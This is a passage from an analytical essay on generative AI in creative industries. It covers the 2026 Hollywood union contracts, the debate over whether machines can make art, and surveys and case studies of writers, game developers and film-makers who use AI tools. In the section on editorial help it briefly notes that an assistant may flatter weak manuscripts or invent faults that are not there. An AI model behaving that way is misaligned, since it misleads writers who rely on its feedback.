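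The Writers Guild of America answers that its health fund was a more urgent problem. The fund was running short as jobs became scarcer and medical costs rose. The Guild estimates that a writer must earn nearly $190,000 a year for the resulting contributions to cover the average cost of care, and many who qualify for coverage earn far less. The new contract should bring the fund at least $321 million more over its term, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In its Q&A for members, the Guild explains that the committee accepted a four-year term to get those contributions.

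This is a good reason for the deal, but the critics are right that the AI terms barely changed. The Guild chose a definite gain in health cover over a fight about payment for AI training that it might have lost. The drawback is that the 2023 wording, which gives Llama and Dall-E as examples of generative AI, will probably govern scripts until 2030.

The 2026 MBA also sets a higher minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of a script. The Guild did not present this as an AI protection, but a writer who has to throw out a bad machine draft without knowing where it came from could qualify for it. The minimum applies only if the writer's contract uses the term "page-one rewrite", and it is only about half of what Article 72 requires.

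### What the actors won

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has a harder problem in one respect, because a studio can use AI to generate the performance. Its members approved a new four-year contract on 4 June 2026 with 91.4 percent in favour, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026).

The contract treats two kinds of generated performance separately. A digital replica copies a particular performer's voice or likeness. Under the 2023 terms, studios already had to get performers' consent for replicas and pay for them. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) describes extensive revisions to those terms, including limits on replicas of children and rules on how companies store and transfer replica files.

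A synthetic performer is not based on any particular person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress". According to the union, quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers "do not intend" to put a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one in such a role must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic adds value over both a live actor and a digital replica, which could do most of the same things but would earn a member a fee. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the fee an actor would have received.

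Observers had expected the union to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer would pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a non-starter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, presents the vagueness as a strength, because a studio cannot know how an arbitrator will rule and its shooting schedule may not have room for a process that would take about a month. His argument seems plausible for a small part in a television episode, but is less convincing for an expensive film, where a month is easy to plan for and the possible savings are larger.

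The "Tilly Tax" resembles the rule screenwriters already have, since both remove the saving from using AI and let the studio decide whether it is worth using anyway. The rule the actors accepted instead requires the studio to justify its choice, but sets no fixed penalty if it fails to do so. That rule does apply when the studio hires no human at all, a case Article 72 does not address.

### How anyone would discover a breach

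The union can see a synthetic actor on screen, but a writer who receives a machine-written draft has to rely on the studio to disclose where it came from. The studio has a motive not to, since at minimum rates it would save $80,747 by passing the draft off as human work. An AI detector might raise suspicion, but it could not show who generated the pages or whether the studio knew.

The Guild relies heavily on its members to report violations. It asks anyone who is told to use AI, or who receives AI material, to contact its research department, and it has set up an advisory committee to hear what writers encounter at work. This should catch open violations, such as a producer telling a writers' room to use ChatGPT, but it will catch few hidden ones.

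In a dispute over credit, the studio must give the Guild all the available source material and everything the participating writers wrote, but under Article 72 a machine's draft is neither. To uncover a hidden draft this way, the Guild would have to rely on the studio's broader duty to furnish "all available information relative to the arbitration". The Guild also keeps its right under federal labour law to request information it needs to enforce the contract, which may be its best tool once it suspects something specific. The regular meetings with studios are less promising, because confidentiality agreements cover them and the studios describe their own conduct.

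Studios face the same difficulty. A screenwriter who secretly drafts with a chatbot is breaking the rule on consent, and the studio may never find out. Article 72 probably works best against large companies that keep records, employ lawyers and have many people who might talk. It is harder to enforce against a small producer working alone with a chatbot, who may not even realise that the rules apply.

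Some AI use is visible to writers, such as when someone asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with it. The Guild tells members to refuse, arguing that a transcript amounts to written material that the writer has supplied for free.

### Writers without such a contract

The MBA binds only the companies that have signed it. Even within the Guild's field, separate terms cover animation, video games and podcasts. Writers on non-union productions have whatever protection their individual contracts provide.

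Novelists are further from anything like Article 72, partly because they are self-employed. Screenwriters usually work as employees, so they can bargain through a union, but in return the studio owns the copyright in what they write. Novelists normally keep their copyright, but American antitrust law makes it risky for self-employed people to set terms together. As a result, novelists can sue over AI training, which most screenwriters cannot, but they have no collective agreement on how publishers use AI.

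Book authors have used petitions instead. In June 2025, authors including Jodi Picoult and Paul Tremblay signed an open letter asking the largest American publishers to promise never to release machine-made books, not to replace staff with AI, and to hire only human audiobook narrators. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the letter gathered more than 1,100 signatures in under 24 hours. Publishers who ignore a petition risk only bad publicity, whereas the MBA can be enforced against studios through arbitration.

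In October 2026 Wired reported on what bestselling authors and publishing staff thought of AI tools at the five biggest American publishers. According to a summary in The A.V. Club's *Read This*, one author found invented quotations from their own novel in the publisher's marketing copy, and felt "gaslit" when they complained. Others suspected that AI had made revisions that did not entirely make sense. One asked why authors should stay with a publisher that hands its work to a machine, when they could do that themselves. Another resented publishers for "feeding at both sides of the trough" by collecting settlements from AI companies and then using the technology.

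Employees had complaints too. In 2024 Macmillan held a welcome party for a chatbot called NOA, which it encouraged staff to use for emails, market research and performance goals. One employee found it counterproductive, and the company later replaced it with Google's Gemini. A Macmillan spokesperson told Wired that the leadership had not directed staff to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process.

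These anonymous accounts come from a few people and do not show how common the problem is. AI use itself is common in the trade. In a Book Industry Study Group survey reported by Publishers Weekly, nearly half of book professionals used AI at work, while 98 percent had significant concerns about it. Publishers defend its use by saying that it helps authors. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Sara Lloyd, who leads AI work at Pan Macmillan, argues that it lets editors and marketers concentrate on strategy, creative work and relationships. That may be true of routine work, but it does not resolve the complaint of an author whose publisher has advertised a novel with lines that are not in it.

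The complaints in Wired are mostly about what publishers do to a book without involving the author. Nobody in The A.V. Club's summary describes being ordered to write with AI. Article 72 would not help much even if novelists had it, since it covers who writes a script, not who writes the advertising. Novelists would need a right to know when a publisher uses AI on their book, and to refuse. The Authors Guild has recommended best practices for publishers, which, according to Jane Friedman, would allow AI detection tools only if publishers use them openly and with the author's permission. A bestselling novelist may be able to get similar promises written into a contract, but a first-time author has much less leverage.

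Freelancers have even less control. Agencies already give many translators a machine translation and pay them a reduced "post-editing" rate to correct it, which is the practice the screenwriters' contract is meant to prevent. A copywriter or illustrator can refuse those terms, but the client can then offer the work to someone else.

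## The argument that a machine cannot make art

Some creators believe art needs a person behind it, and would object to machine-made work even if every author had consented to training and every studio honoured its union contracts. The songwriter Nick Cave argued this in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose novella "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*, made the best-known version of this argument in The New Yorker in August 2024.

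### Chiang's argument from choices

Chiang's essay described art as "something that results from making a lot of choices". Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, calls this "pretty darn vague". The criticism is fair, since filling in a tax return also takes a lot of choices and isn't art. Chiang is more precise in a later interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, where he calls art "a concentrated form of intention". Under this definition, choices matter because each one expresses something the artist meant.

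Ted Chiang said in a radio interview that "a writer needs to have control over every sentence in a novel" (Michigan Public, *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, 2024). Someone who types a short prompt decides only a few things about the story, and the program has to supply the rest. The little that the person meant is then stretched over many pages, which Chiang calls a "dilution of intention".

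Chiang also offers an analogy in which a customer types a plot idea into a kiosk, and a librarian behind it finds the closest existing book, changes the proper nouns and hands it over. He says the customer is a plagiarist, not an author, even if the book is out of copyright. He grants that language models may not return anything so close to an original, but thinks this makes no ethical difference. It seems to make some, because if the text resembles no particular book, it is hard to say whose work the customer has passed off. The analogy still supports the simpler point that having an idea for a book is not the same as writing one.

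Chiang accepts more uses of AI in art than the title of his essay, "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", suggests. He has no objection to writers using AI to prompt themselves to write, the way Philip K. Dick tossed coins and consulted the I Ching to plot *The Man in the High Castle*. He also thinks machine learning could be useful to artists if the controls were predictable and offered many "degrees of freedom", as Photoshop's do. He objects that text prompts give too little control "if they are short". By that reasoning, an artist who steers a generator at length has a better claim to the result. Yet he also predicts that any really fruitful tool of this kind "will not involve generative AI", and his argument about short prompts does not establish that.

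Chiang's argument is stronger when applied to prose. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he cannot picture a technology that gives greater control over them. A novelist who wants a particular sentence can type it, whereas a film director may need software to get an image onto the screen.

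The argument also has a gap. The essay's title makes a claim about machines, but the point about short prompts concerns the people who type them. The model still makes the choices that a short prompt leaves open. To show that the result is not art, Chiang also needs the premise that a model's choices do not count as artistic choices.

*Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) proposes a way to test that premise. People often explain a chess program by treating it as if it had goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance. If researchers could reconstruct a generated picture as a series of artistic choices, each adding to its aesthetic value, they would have grounds for treating the generator the same way. Models that outline a story before writing it probably come closer to passing this test than the systems of 2022 did. But passing would show only that the choices fit together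 as if they had a purpose, not that the model meant anything by them, which is what Chiang and Cave care about.

### Cave and Sanderson on the work of making

A fan sent Nick Cave a song that ChatGPT had written in his style. Cave replied in *Issue #218* (2023) of his newsletter, The Red Hand Files. "This song sucks", he wrote, but most of the letter explains why a better one would not change his mind. He says songs "arise out of suffering", by which he mainly means songwriters' struggle against their own limits, which they sometimes get past. ChatGPT "has endured nothing", so in his view it can only imitate songs that came from such a struggle.

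Taken literally, Cave's argument that a song must come from struggle would rule out one that came easily to a cheerful writer. Listeners also cannot check how much anyone struggled. Cave is more persuasive about the listener, who recognises in a great song "their own blood, their own struggle, their own suffering". That recognition is mistaken if whatever made the song has never struggled with anything.

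The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson is concerned instead with how making art changes the artist. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Art*, Sanderson (2026) admits that he could not tell AI passages from Robin Hobb's in an informal test run by another novelist. He dislikes how developers trained their models and worries about the environmental impact, but says he would object to AI art even if neither were a problem. He thinks anyone in his audience could now prompt a model to produce a better novel than his first, but says that writing that book and the four after it made him able to write *Elantris*. He compares the finished book to a receipt or a diploma. Writing a novel does not change a language model in this way, because generating text does not alter its parameters.

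This is a good reason for people to keep writing, and especially for beginners not to hand the work to a machine. It is a weaker reason to deny that the output is art, because readers get the book and not the author's growth. Sanderson partly concedes this when he concludes that "Art is what we define it to be". If so, he is asking society to exclude machines, and society could decide otherwise. He also doesn't object to machines as such, since he would applaud Data, the android in *Star Trek* who painted and wrote poetry to grow.

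### Product, process and relation

Critics of machine art often run together three claims:

- Product: what the machine makes is poor.
- Process: nobody meant what the work contains, or struggled to make it.
- Relation: art passes something from one person to another, and a generated work has no person at the sending end.

Cave makes all of these arguments in his short letter. He says that the song is bad, that no struggle produced it, and that it cannot give the listener a shared experience.

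A blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without knowing which are machine-made, can refute only the claim about the product. The other two claims concern who made the text and how, which such a test hides. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that readers trained in the humanities could not reliably identify machine-made poems, but says that its data "cannot resolve these philosophical positions". Cave had already allowed that a machine might in time write a song "on the surface, indistinguishable from an original", but he would still have called it a replication. The editors of a recent issue of the journal Dædalus took a similar view when they printed an AI-generated story under an invented author's name. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, quotes them as saying that "generation is not imagination", while granting that AI can imitate voice, structure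 and "even surprise".

Quoting bad AI prose does not support the view that art needs intention. Oliver (2024) made a related complaint in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*. He agreed that AI was not writing good poetry at the time, but thought the reason was still unknown, whereas Chiang treated the technology itself as a barrier to good art of any sort.

Richard Linklater, who directed *Boyhood*, told AFP that "AI is not going to make a film" because he doubts it can manage storytelling and characters that connect "to humanity" (*AI cannot make cinema, director Linklater says*, 2025). This is at least partly a prediction about the films AI can make, so a good enough generated film would count against it.

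The screenwriter Charlie Kaufman is more concerned with connection between people. In Gizmodo's *Charlie Kaufman Holds Hollywood Responsible for Today's 'Terrible' World*, he says people are lost if they do not connect with "other humans who have the experiences that we have". He criticizes studios as harshly as software, saying that executives who try to work out what audiences want are "doing what AI does". By his standard, many films made entirely by people would also fail.

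Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*, likes to search the background of a shot for details that somebody placed there. On a podcast quoted in The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking*, he said that once he learns AI generated one of them, he is ready to conclude that "almost any choice in that project is arbitrary". A viewer's close attention depends on trust that it will be rewarded, and a single generated prop can end that trust even if it looks perfect.

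To support the relation claim, Chiang imagines a machine that produces a profoundly moving picture at every press of a button. He argues that nobody could respond to each picture as they might to *Guernica*, because they would know they could press again. He concludes that the value of art is "not solely inherent to the object". This is plausible, but the machine differs from a human artist in two ways, since it has no intentions and its supply is unlimited. A human painter who produced a thousand fine pictures an hour might also come to seem disposable. Experiments that tell readers a text is machine-made can measure how much this knowledge affects them, but they can't establish whether it should.

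A more basic objection is that audiences have often done without authors. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) points to epic poems handed down by recitation, and describes the search for an author of AI-generated media as "a power move", an attempt to fix what a work means and what belongs in the canon. Epics show that audiences do not need a relation to a named individual, but they may still need one to people, since listeners who knew nothing about the poet still assumed that human beings had made the poem. Newport, in *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, argues that reading is a kind of telepathy between author and reader, and calls machine-made books a "simulation of love". The phrase is strong, but a reader who learned that a favourite novel had no author might feel cheated of that connection.

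### Winterson's defence of the grief story

In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X a story written by an unreleased model. The prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief" (Project Narrative, 2025). Metafiction draws attention to its own making, and the story's narrator begins by admitting to the instructions behind it. Altman wrote that this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him.

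The novelist Jeanette Winterson defended the story in The Guardian, calling it "beautiful and moving". According to Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, she accepted that machines do not feel but argued that they can be "taught what feeling feels like". This answers Cave directly, because a model that learns from millions of human accounts of loss can write accurately about loss even though it has lost nothing. Novelists also write convincingly about griefs they have not experienced, partly by drawing on what they have read.

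Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* finds the story unimpressive and doubts that Winterson really loved it. It argues that "no one would have cared" if a literary magazine had printed the story under a human pen name. That is probably right, but readers who knew where the story came from were responding to something real about it, because a narrator who confesses to having no feelings is more interesting when the confession is true. This is close to Chiang's own view that the value of a work depends partly on its context.

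Winterson's defence is therefore effective against the claim that a machine's lack of experience must make its writing worthless. It is less effective against the claims about process and relation, because it leaves open whether anyone meant the story or was speaking through it. The story is also an unusually favourable example, because grief as described by something that cannot grieve is one of the few subjects on which a model's lack of experience helps. Chiang allows for this case. He told Princeton that using language models to write about language models might open up some possibilities, though he expects the results to stay a niche.

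### Photography and collage

Defenders of AI art often compare the generator to a camera. Critics of early photography complained that a machine did the work and that "the picture is only an accident", a phrase quoted in Spike Art Magazine's *Machina Lucida*. Photographers could reply that they chose the subject and the framing, and later cameras gave them control over shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity to light. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) cites the researcher Aaron Hertzmann, who regards generative models as tools that enable art, as cameras do, and art itself as "an interaction between social agents".

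The comparison to a camera is effective against Chiang's complaint about small inputs and large outputs, since pressing a shutter takes very little input. It does not show that every photograph is art, and few people would call security camera footage art. It also does not show that a machine can make art on its own, because if the model is a camera, the artist is the person using it.

Cave has come to accept something like this. In The Red Hand Files' *Issue #332* (2025), he describes a film that his friend Andrew Dominik made for the fortieth anniversary of the song "Tupelo", using AI to animate archival photographs. Cave expected to dislike it but found it "soulful" and "moving", and his view of AI as an artistic device softened. But Dominik, an experienced director, had made the film as a gift for a friend, so it had an intention and a recipient. Cave still has serious reservations about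 writers who use ChatGPT for creative work.

The science fiction writer Ken Liu takes the comparison with cameras further. In The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI* (2025), he says that having AI imitate novels is like using a film camera to record stage plays, and asks what the AI equivalent of cinema would be. Writing for Big Think, he admits that he has no certain answer. Chiang asks nearly the same question about the electric guitar, which he says led to new kinds of music without letting musicians play faster. The two writers mainly disagree about whether generative AI could lead to a new art form, and neither can yet point to one that would settle the question.

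Collage is a closer analogy for how some people use generators. A collagist may draw nothing and still be the artist, because the work is choosing and arranging the scraps. *The Prompt Artists* similarly describes the AI artist as a *bricoleur*, someone who makes things by experimenting with whatever materials are available. The comparison with collage answers the kiosk analogy for a person who generates many fragments, discards most of them and builds something from the rest. It is a weak defence of someone who accepts the first complete story, because that person has made only one choice and has not arranged anything.

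### Revision, selection and fine-tuning

Users can also put choices back into the process themselves. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) argues that artists who work with generators can be authors in law because they do not passively accept the output. It discusses one artist who builds his own models and carefully chooses what they are trained on. The paper disputes guidance from the U.S. Copyright Office, which held that the machine ultimately determines how it carries out a user's instructions. It replies that nobody denies Jackson Pollock controlled his paintings, even though he did not control gravity.

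The reply only partly succeeds. Pollock could learn what a flick of the wrist would do because gravity acts the same way every time, but a language model can return two different stories for the same prompt. Chiang's demand that an artist's tools be predictable is harder to meet here than his demand for many choices. Selection makes up for some of the unpredictability, because a writer can reject sentences they didn't foresee.

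A novelist who fine-tunes a model on their own books restores some of their own choices, because the model picks up their habits of rhythm, vocabulary and plot. But the novelist made those choices for earlier stories, and nobody has yet made any for the new one. If the model is fine-tuned on someone else's books, it picks up that writer's habits instead.

### Counting the decisions in a story

A one-line prompt leaves most of a story undecided. Whoever wrote the prompt for the grief story made five decisions, which were that it should be a short story, literary, metafictional, about AI and about grief. Choosing to publish the result was a sixth. If the story runs to 1,000 words, that is about one decision for every 167 words. The model generated the rest, including who has died, what happens, where the story ends and every sentence.

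Now suppose a screenwriter uses a model for a three-page scene of about 600 words, in which two sisters clear out their late mother's kitchen and one finds proof of the other's secret debt. Before generating anything, the writer decides on the setting, the two characters, what each of them wants, how the debt comes to light and how the scene ends. That makes seven decisions. The writer then divides the scene into ten beats, small units of action in which something changes. For each beat, the writer decides what happens, picks one of three generated versions and rewrites four of its six sentences:

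7 + 10 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 67 decisions, or one for every nine words

The count is crude because it treats changing an adjective as equal to changing an ending. Still, the scene contains nearly nineteen times as many decisions per word as the grief story, so on Chiang's account the screenwriter has a much better claim to be its author.

It is harder to say where authorship begins. Chiang told Erickson that in good work every sentence is "the product of a decision you made". Twenty of the scene's sixty sentences are exactly as the model wrote them. If leaving a sentence alone counts as a decision, the screenwriter is the author of the whole scene, but then anyone who carefully reads a chatbot's story and approves each line is the author of that story too. If it doesn't count, the screenwriter is the author of only the plan and the other forty sentences, and nobody is the author of the whole scene.

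The best reading of Chiang is probably between the two. The screenwriter had already decided what each sister wants, and can keep a line because it serves that decision. A person who asked only for a story about grief has much less to judge a line against. On this reading, authorship begins when the writer starts accepting and rejecting sentences to serve something already decided, and it grows from there, with no sharp threshold like the Writers Guild's 33 percent for a screenplay credit.

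As Chiang describes it, the premise of generative AI is that the user puts in very little effort and gets something good. A writer who steers the model more has a better claim to authorship but saves less effort. Chiang points out that the I Ching did not help Dick write any faster, and a screenwriter who makes 67 decisions about three pages may not save much time over typing them.

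## The case made by creators who use the tools

Many creators who use generative AI never ask it for finished prose. BookBub, a service that promotes e-books, surveyed 1,229 authors in 2025 and found that 45 percent used generative AI in their work, 48 percent did not and never planned to, and 7 percent might start. Among the users, 81 percent used it for research, and the next most common uses were marketing material and plotting or outlining. About a third of all respondents used it for plotting, outlining or writing, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*.

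Of the authors who did not use AI, 84 percent considered it unethical, most often because it was trained on copyrighted books. Others enjoyed doing the work themselves or thought AI did it badly. Better models might win over the last group, but probably few of the rest. Many users share the objection to training. In another survey of writers, reported by Publishers Weekly (2025), nearly all non-users and 61 percent of advanced users were concerned about such training.

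BookBub's respondents are not typical of all authors. About 94 percent had self-published at least one book, and 59 percent wrote romance. Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, calls them "the entrepreneurial end of the authorial community". They have to arrange their own covers, editing and advertising, so they have more to hand over to software than a novelist whose publisher does these things. Other surveys still give similar or slightly lower figures. The survey in Publishers Weekly found that 42 percent of 291 fiction authors used AI at least sometimes, and the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* puts the share at a third, mainly for tasks such as looking up information.

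### Game developers and musicians

People who make video games use AI at about the same rate but like it much less. GDC (2026), which organises the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the industry and found that 36 percent used generative AI at work. The figure was 30 percent at game studios and 58 percent at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. Among users, 81 percent used it for research or brainstorming and only 19 percent to generate assets, such as pictures and sounds. Of all respondents, 52 percent thought generative AI was bad for the industry and 7 percent thought it was good. The negative view was most common among visual artists (64 percent) and designers and writers (63 percent).

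GDC's announcement presents the 52 percent as a steep rise from 18 percent two years earlier. But the full report, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), says that changes to the survey make such comparisons difficult and that North Americans and Western Europeans are overrepresented. A separate survey in Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026) found that use had fallen to 29 percent from 36 percent a year earlier, even though the models had improved.

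Using these tools is a poor measure of approval because employees don't always have a choice. "AI is theft," a senior game artist in Ukraine told GDC. "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

Surveys disagree widely about how many musicians use AI. In 2024 Tracklib, a company that licenses samples, found that a quarter of the producers it surveyed used AI. About three-quarters of those users used it to separate recordings into voices and instruments, and only 3 percent generated whole songs. A year later LANDR, which sells automated mastering (the final polish of a recording), reported that 87 percent of music makers used AI somewhere in their work. Adoption probably rose, but much of the gap must come from who each company surveyed and what it counted as AI. LANDR also has a commercial interest in the result. Separating or mastering a recording creates no new music, so neither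 company's overall figure shows how many musicians use AI to compose.

### What users say about each task

Authors who brainstorm with a chatbot do not need its ideas to be good. One told BookBub that its suggestions are "rarely usable on their own" but lead in directions the author had not considered. Another used to spend days stuck on a plot problem and now has "a writing partner who always has advice". Complaints about bland AI prose do not put these writers off, partly because a bland suggestion may help them continue even if they reject it.

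Some writers use AI to get past a bad first draft. One author comes up with the idea, has the model produce a draft and then takes over, on the principle that "writing is what happens once you have a draft". A non-user who had tried AI a few times said it made more work because so much needed rewriting. Both could be right, because the time saved depends on how many of the generated sentences the writer keeps. A writer who wants to decide on every sentence, as Ted Chiang thinks a novelist should, saves little.

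Checking continuity is easier to defend. Writers of long series use AI to compile a "series bible", a reference file of characters, places and past events, and to look for contradictions. If the model flags that a character's eyes were brown in the second chapter and green in the ninth, the writer can check both pages in a minute. The writer gives up no creative decisions and can quickly dismiss false alarms, though the model may miss real errors.

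AI feedback on a manuscript is harder to check, but even some opponents of AI accept it. One author told BookBub that creating with AI is unethical but using it "to read your own work so you can edit it" is acceptable. Other authors ask AI whether a new passage matches the tone of the rest.

In marketing and administration, creators mostly value AI for relieving them of chores. Online shops require book descriptions of different lengths, so one author writes a long one by hand and has AI cut it to 150, 250 or 300 words. Others upload advertising figures to see which adverts make money. A neurodivergent game developer, quoted by 80 Level, uses AI to break big projects into manageable tasks. Few of these writers would feel they had lost anything of themselves by using AI for a product description, though a copywriter might otherwise have been paid to write it.

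### Character artists and the line around one's own craft

The same person can welcome one kind of generative AI and resent another. *ORIBA* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 artists who draw original characters, which they invent and develop for their own pleasure, often over years. Before trying anything, the artists rated their attitudes toward AI on a five-point scale. Text-based AI such as ChatGPT averaged 4.07, and image generators such as Midjourney averaged 3.07. No artist rated text AI below 3, while the ratings for image generators ran from 1 to 5.

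The artists then used ORIBA, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that plays the artist's own character. Before each reply, it sums up the conversation, relates it to the character's profile, forms an impression of the speaker, and decides how the character behaves and what to do. The artist can read these steps as well as the reply. One artist's character, an alien octopus, unexpectedly wanted to see fireworks, and the artist then drew the scene. Another artist had ORIBA name a family of wolves. Half of the group voluntarily made new pictures after the sessions.

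The sample is tiny, and people who answer an advert for a chatbot study probably like chatbots more than most artists do. But the participants' reasons are informative. One said that image generators use pictures without permission and often clearly reflect the styles of the people who made those pictures. ORIBA did none of the drawing, so the artists could treat its words as raw material.

Language models were also trained on other people's work without permission, so consent alone cannot explain the difference. These artists seem to object most to AI in their own craft. Some novelists in BookBub's survey do the reverse, generating character portraits and social media images while insisting that they write every word. Illustrators might object to that as much as novelists would to a machine-written chapter.

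### Coral Hart

A South African romance writer in her forties, who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart, is an extreme example of a creator who works with generative AI. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she says she has published 371 books since February 2025, or more than four a week. The Decoder reports that she produced over 200 of them in 2025 and writes under 21 pen names.

Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI before she spent three months learning the various models. She decides on the concept, the style, the characters and an outline of each chapter, and her system generates the book from these. She says anyone who simply asks a chatbot for a novel will get "a flaming dumpster fire of trash", because the chatbot has nothing to work with. The first draft is generally not good, so she runs it through AI for a developmental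 edit, which deals with structure and character, and again to fix dropped plot threads, flat middles and characters' eyes that change colour. A human proofreader then removes any remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

Her account also shows how quickly the tools have changed. At first she generated one paragraph at a time, usually with two or three prompts for each, but now she can draft a whole book at once. During an interview with The New York Times, one of her programs finished a novel about a rancher and a city girl in about 45 minutes.

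She uses different models for different scenes. She finds ChatGPT good at dialogue but "terrible at prose", Claude good at structure but bad at sex scenes, and Grok "completely unhinged" but useful for the more explicit passages. She complains that chatbots rush to the end of a love scene when romance readers want slow-building tension. Sonia Rompoti, a psychologist in Athens who writes romances with AI, wanted plus-size heroines, but the model kept caricaturing them, once by having a chair groan when the heroine sat down.

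Hart makes far fewer decisions per word than the screenwriter in the earlier example. If she makes 50 decisions about character and style and five about each of 30 chapters, she makes 200 decisions in a 50,000-word novel, or one for every 250 words. That is a lower rate than for OpenAI's grief story, which had a one-line prompt. The proofreader's changes would raise the count, but on Chiang's account Hart is closer to a publisher who commissions books than to a novelist.

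Hart answers critics by pointing to her sales. "Readers don't read rubbish books; they return them," she says. But her sales figures are hard to reconcile. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites reported sales of 50,000 copies for 200 novels, an average of 250 each. By October 2026 Hart estimated that she had sold more than a million books, and earned over $1 million that year. The larger sales figure may include books she wrote without AI, and her business may have grown very fast.

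She also profits from the belief that the method works, since she runs a coaching business, Plot Prose, and is about to launch software for AI authors. The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market* reported in February that she had coached more than 1,600 people, while The Straits Times says several hundred. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* points out that both AI romance authors in the Times article sell courses on how to do it.

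Speed does not guarantee sales. The MIT page describes another author, Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows. Some have sold no copies. If Hart does much better, the reason is probably her market research and knowledge of the genre, which she had before the software existed.

### Rie Kudan

The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan used AI far more sparingly. Her novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in January 2024. She then told reporters that about 5 percent of it was taken word for word from generative AI. Many headlines gave the true but misleading impression that a chatbot had helped write a prize-winning book.

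The novel is about an architect designing a comfortable high-rise prison in the middle of Tokyo, in a society that smooths over disagreement with gentle, evasive language. The characters consult a chatbot, and Kudan explained that the generated sentences were its answers. She got them by putting questions to a real model. She wrote the rest herself, including the architect's reactions to the answers.

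The usual complaint about AI prose hardly applies to Kudan's novel, because the AI text is a chatbot's speech and its bland courtesy fits the book's subject. She used it much as a novelist might paste in a real advertisement or official form. The method would not work for most novels, since few have a machine as a character. In 2025 she took the opposite approach in a short story for a Japanese magazine, with AI writing about 95 percent of the text.

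### A film made from generated clips

The Toronto group Shy Kids made *Air Head* in early 2024 with a pre-release version of OpenAI's Sora. The film runs under 90 seconds and follows a man with a yellow balloon for a head. The group wrote the script and recorded the narration, and Sora produced the footage from written descriptions.

Patrick Cederberg, who did much of the technical work, told the visual effects site fxguide that the group generated hundreds of clips, most of them ten to twenty seconds long. He guessed that they made about 300 times as much footage as they used. Sora could not keep the character the same from one shot to the next. The balloon changed colour, or had a face on it, and the group had to fix these faults by hand in ordinary effects software. Three people worked on the film for about two weeks.

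Later generators are more consistent, so a film-maker would now throw away less, but Shy Kids' division of labour is still a useful contrast with Hart's. They spent most of their effort after generation, in choosing, cutting and repairing, much as an editor builds a documentary from an archive. Hart makes most of her decisions before generation and leaves a large part of the repair to software. Shy Kids therefore have a good claim to authorship of their film, even though a model produced nearly every image in it. The software also gave them images that a small group could not easily have filmed, of a man with a balloon for a head in many different places, whereas a novelist does not lack the means to produce sentences.

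### Editorial help for people who cannot get it

Some users defend AI on grounds of fairness. Stan, in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, argues that it can give aspiring novelists editorial input they have long struggled to get. Literary agents usually reject a manuscript without explaining why, and a freelance editor's report on a full novel can easily cost more than $1,000. Even full-time authors in the United States earned a median of $10,000 from their books. One author told BookBub that they would prefer to be "a purist" but could not yet afford to hire people for the editing and artwork.

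This is a good argument as far as cost goes. A chatbot will read a whole novel at midnight and answer a tenth question about the same chapter. Many beginners couldn't realistically hire an editor, so their use of a chatbot takes no work from one.

The quality of the advice is less certain. Post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people like praise, so an assistant may be too kind to a weak manuscript. A writer can ask for harsh criticism, but the assistant may then list faults that the chapter does not have. Beginners most need free editorial help, but unlike experienced novelists, they often cannot tell which notes are bad. A chatbot also cannot persuade a publisher to buy a promising book, as a good agent or editor can.

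### Lost skill and crowded shops

Many non-users fear that writers who rely on AI will stop learning. One told BookBub that even an ethical AI would "rob" them of the joy and learning opportunities in writing. Brandon Sanderson similarly argues that writing a book changes its author. Users mostly reply that skilled writers get more from the tools. One said that AI makes the same mistakes as beginning writers, and that its user has to "know good writing from bad". Another saves hours on administrative work and uses that time to write.

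The second reply is convincing, since formatting a newsletter does not make anyone a better novelist. The first is partly a concession, because if good results depend on a craft that people learn by writing, someone who generates books from the start may never acquire it. BookBub's survey cannot settle this, because most of its respondents, like Hart, learned to write before ChatGPT existed. Of the respondents, 72 percent had published their first book by 2020 and only 4 percent had done so in the year before the survey. To find out, researchers would have to follow writers who started with AI through several books.

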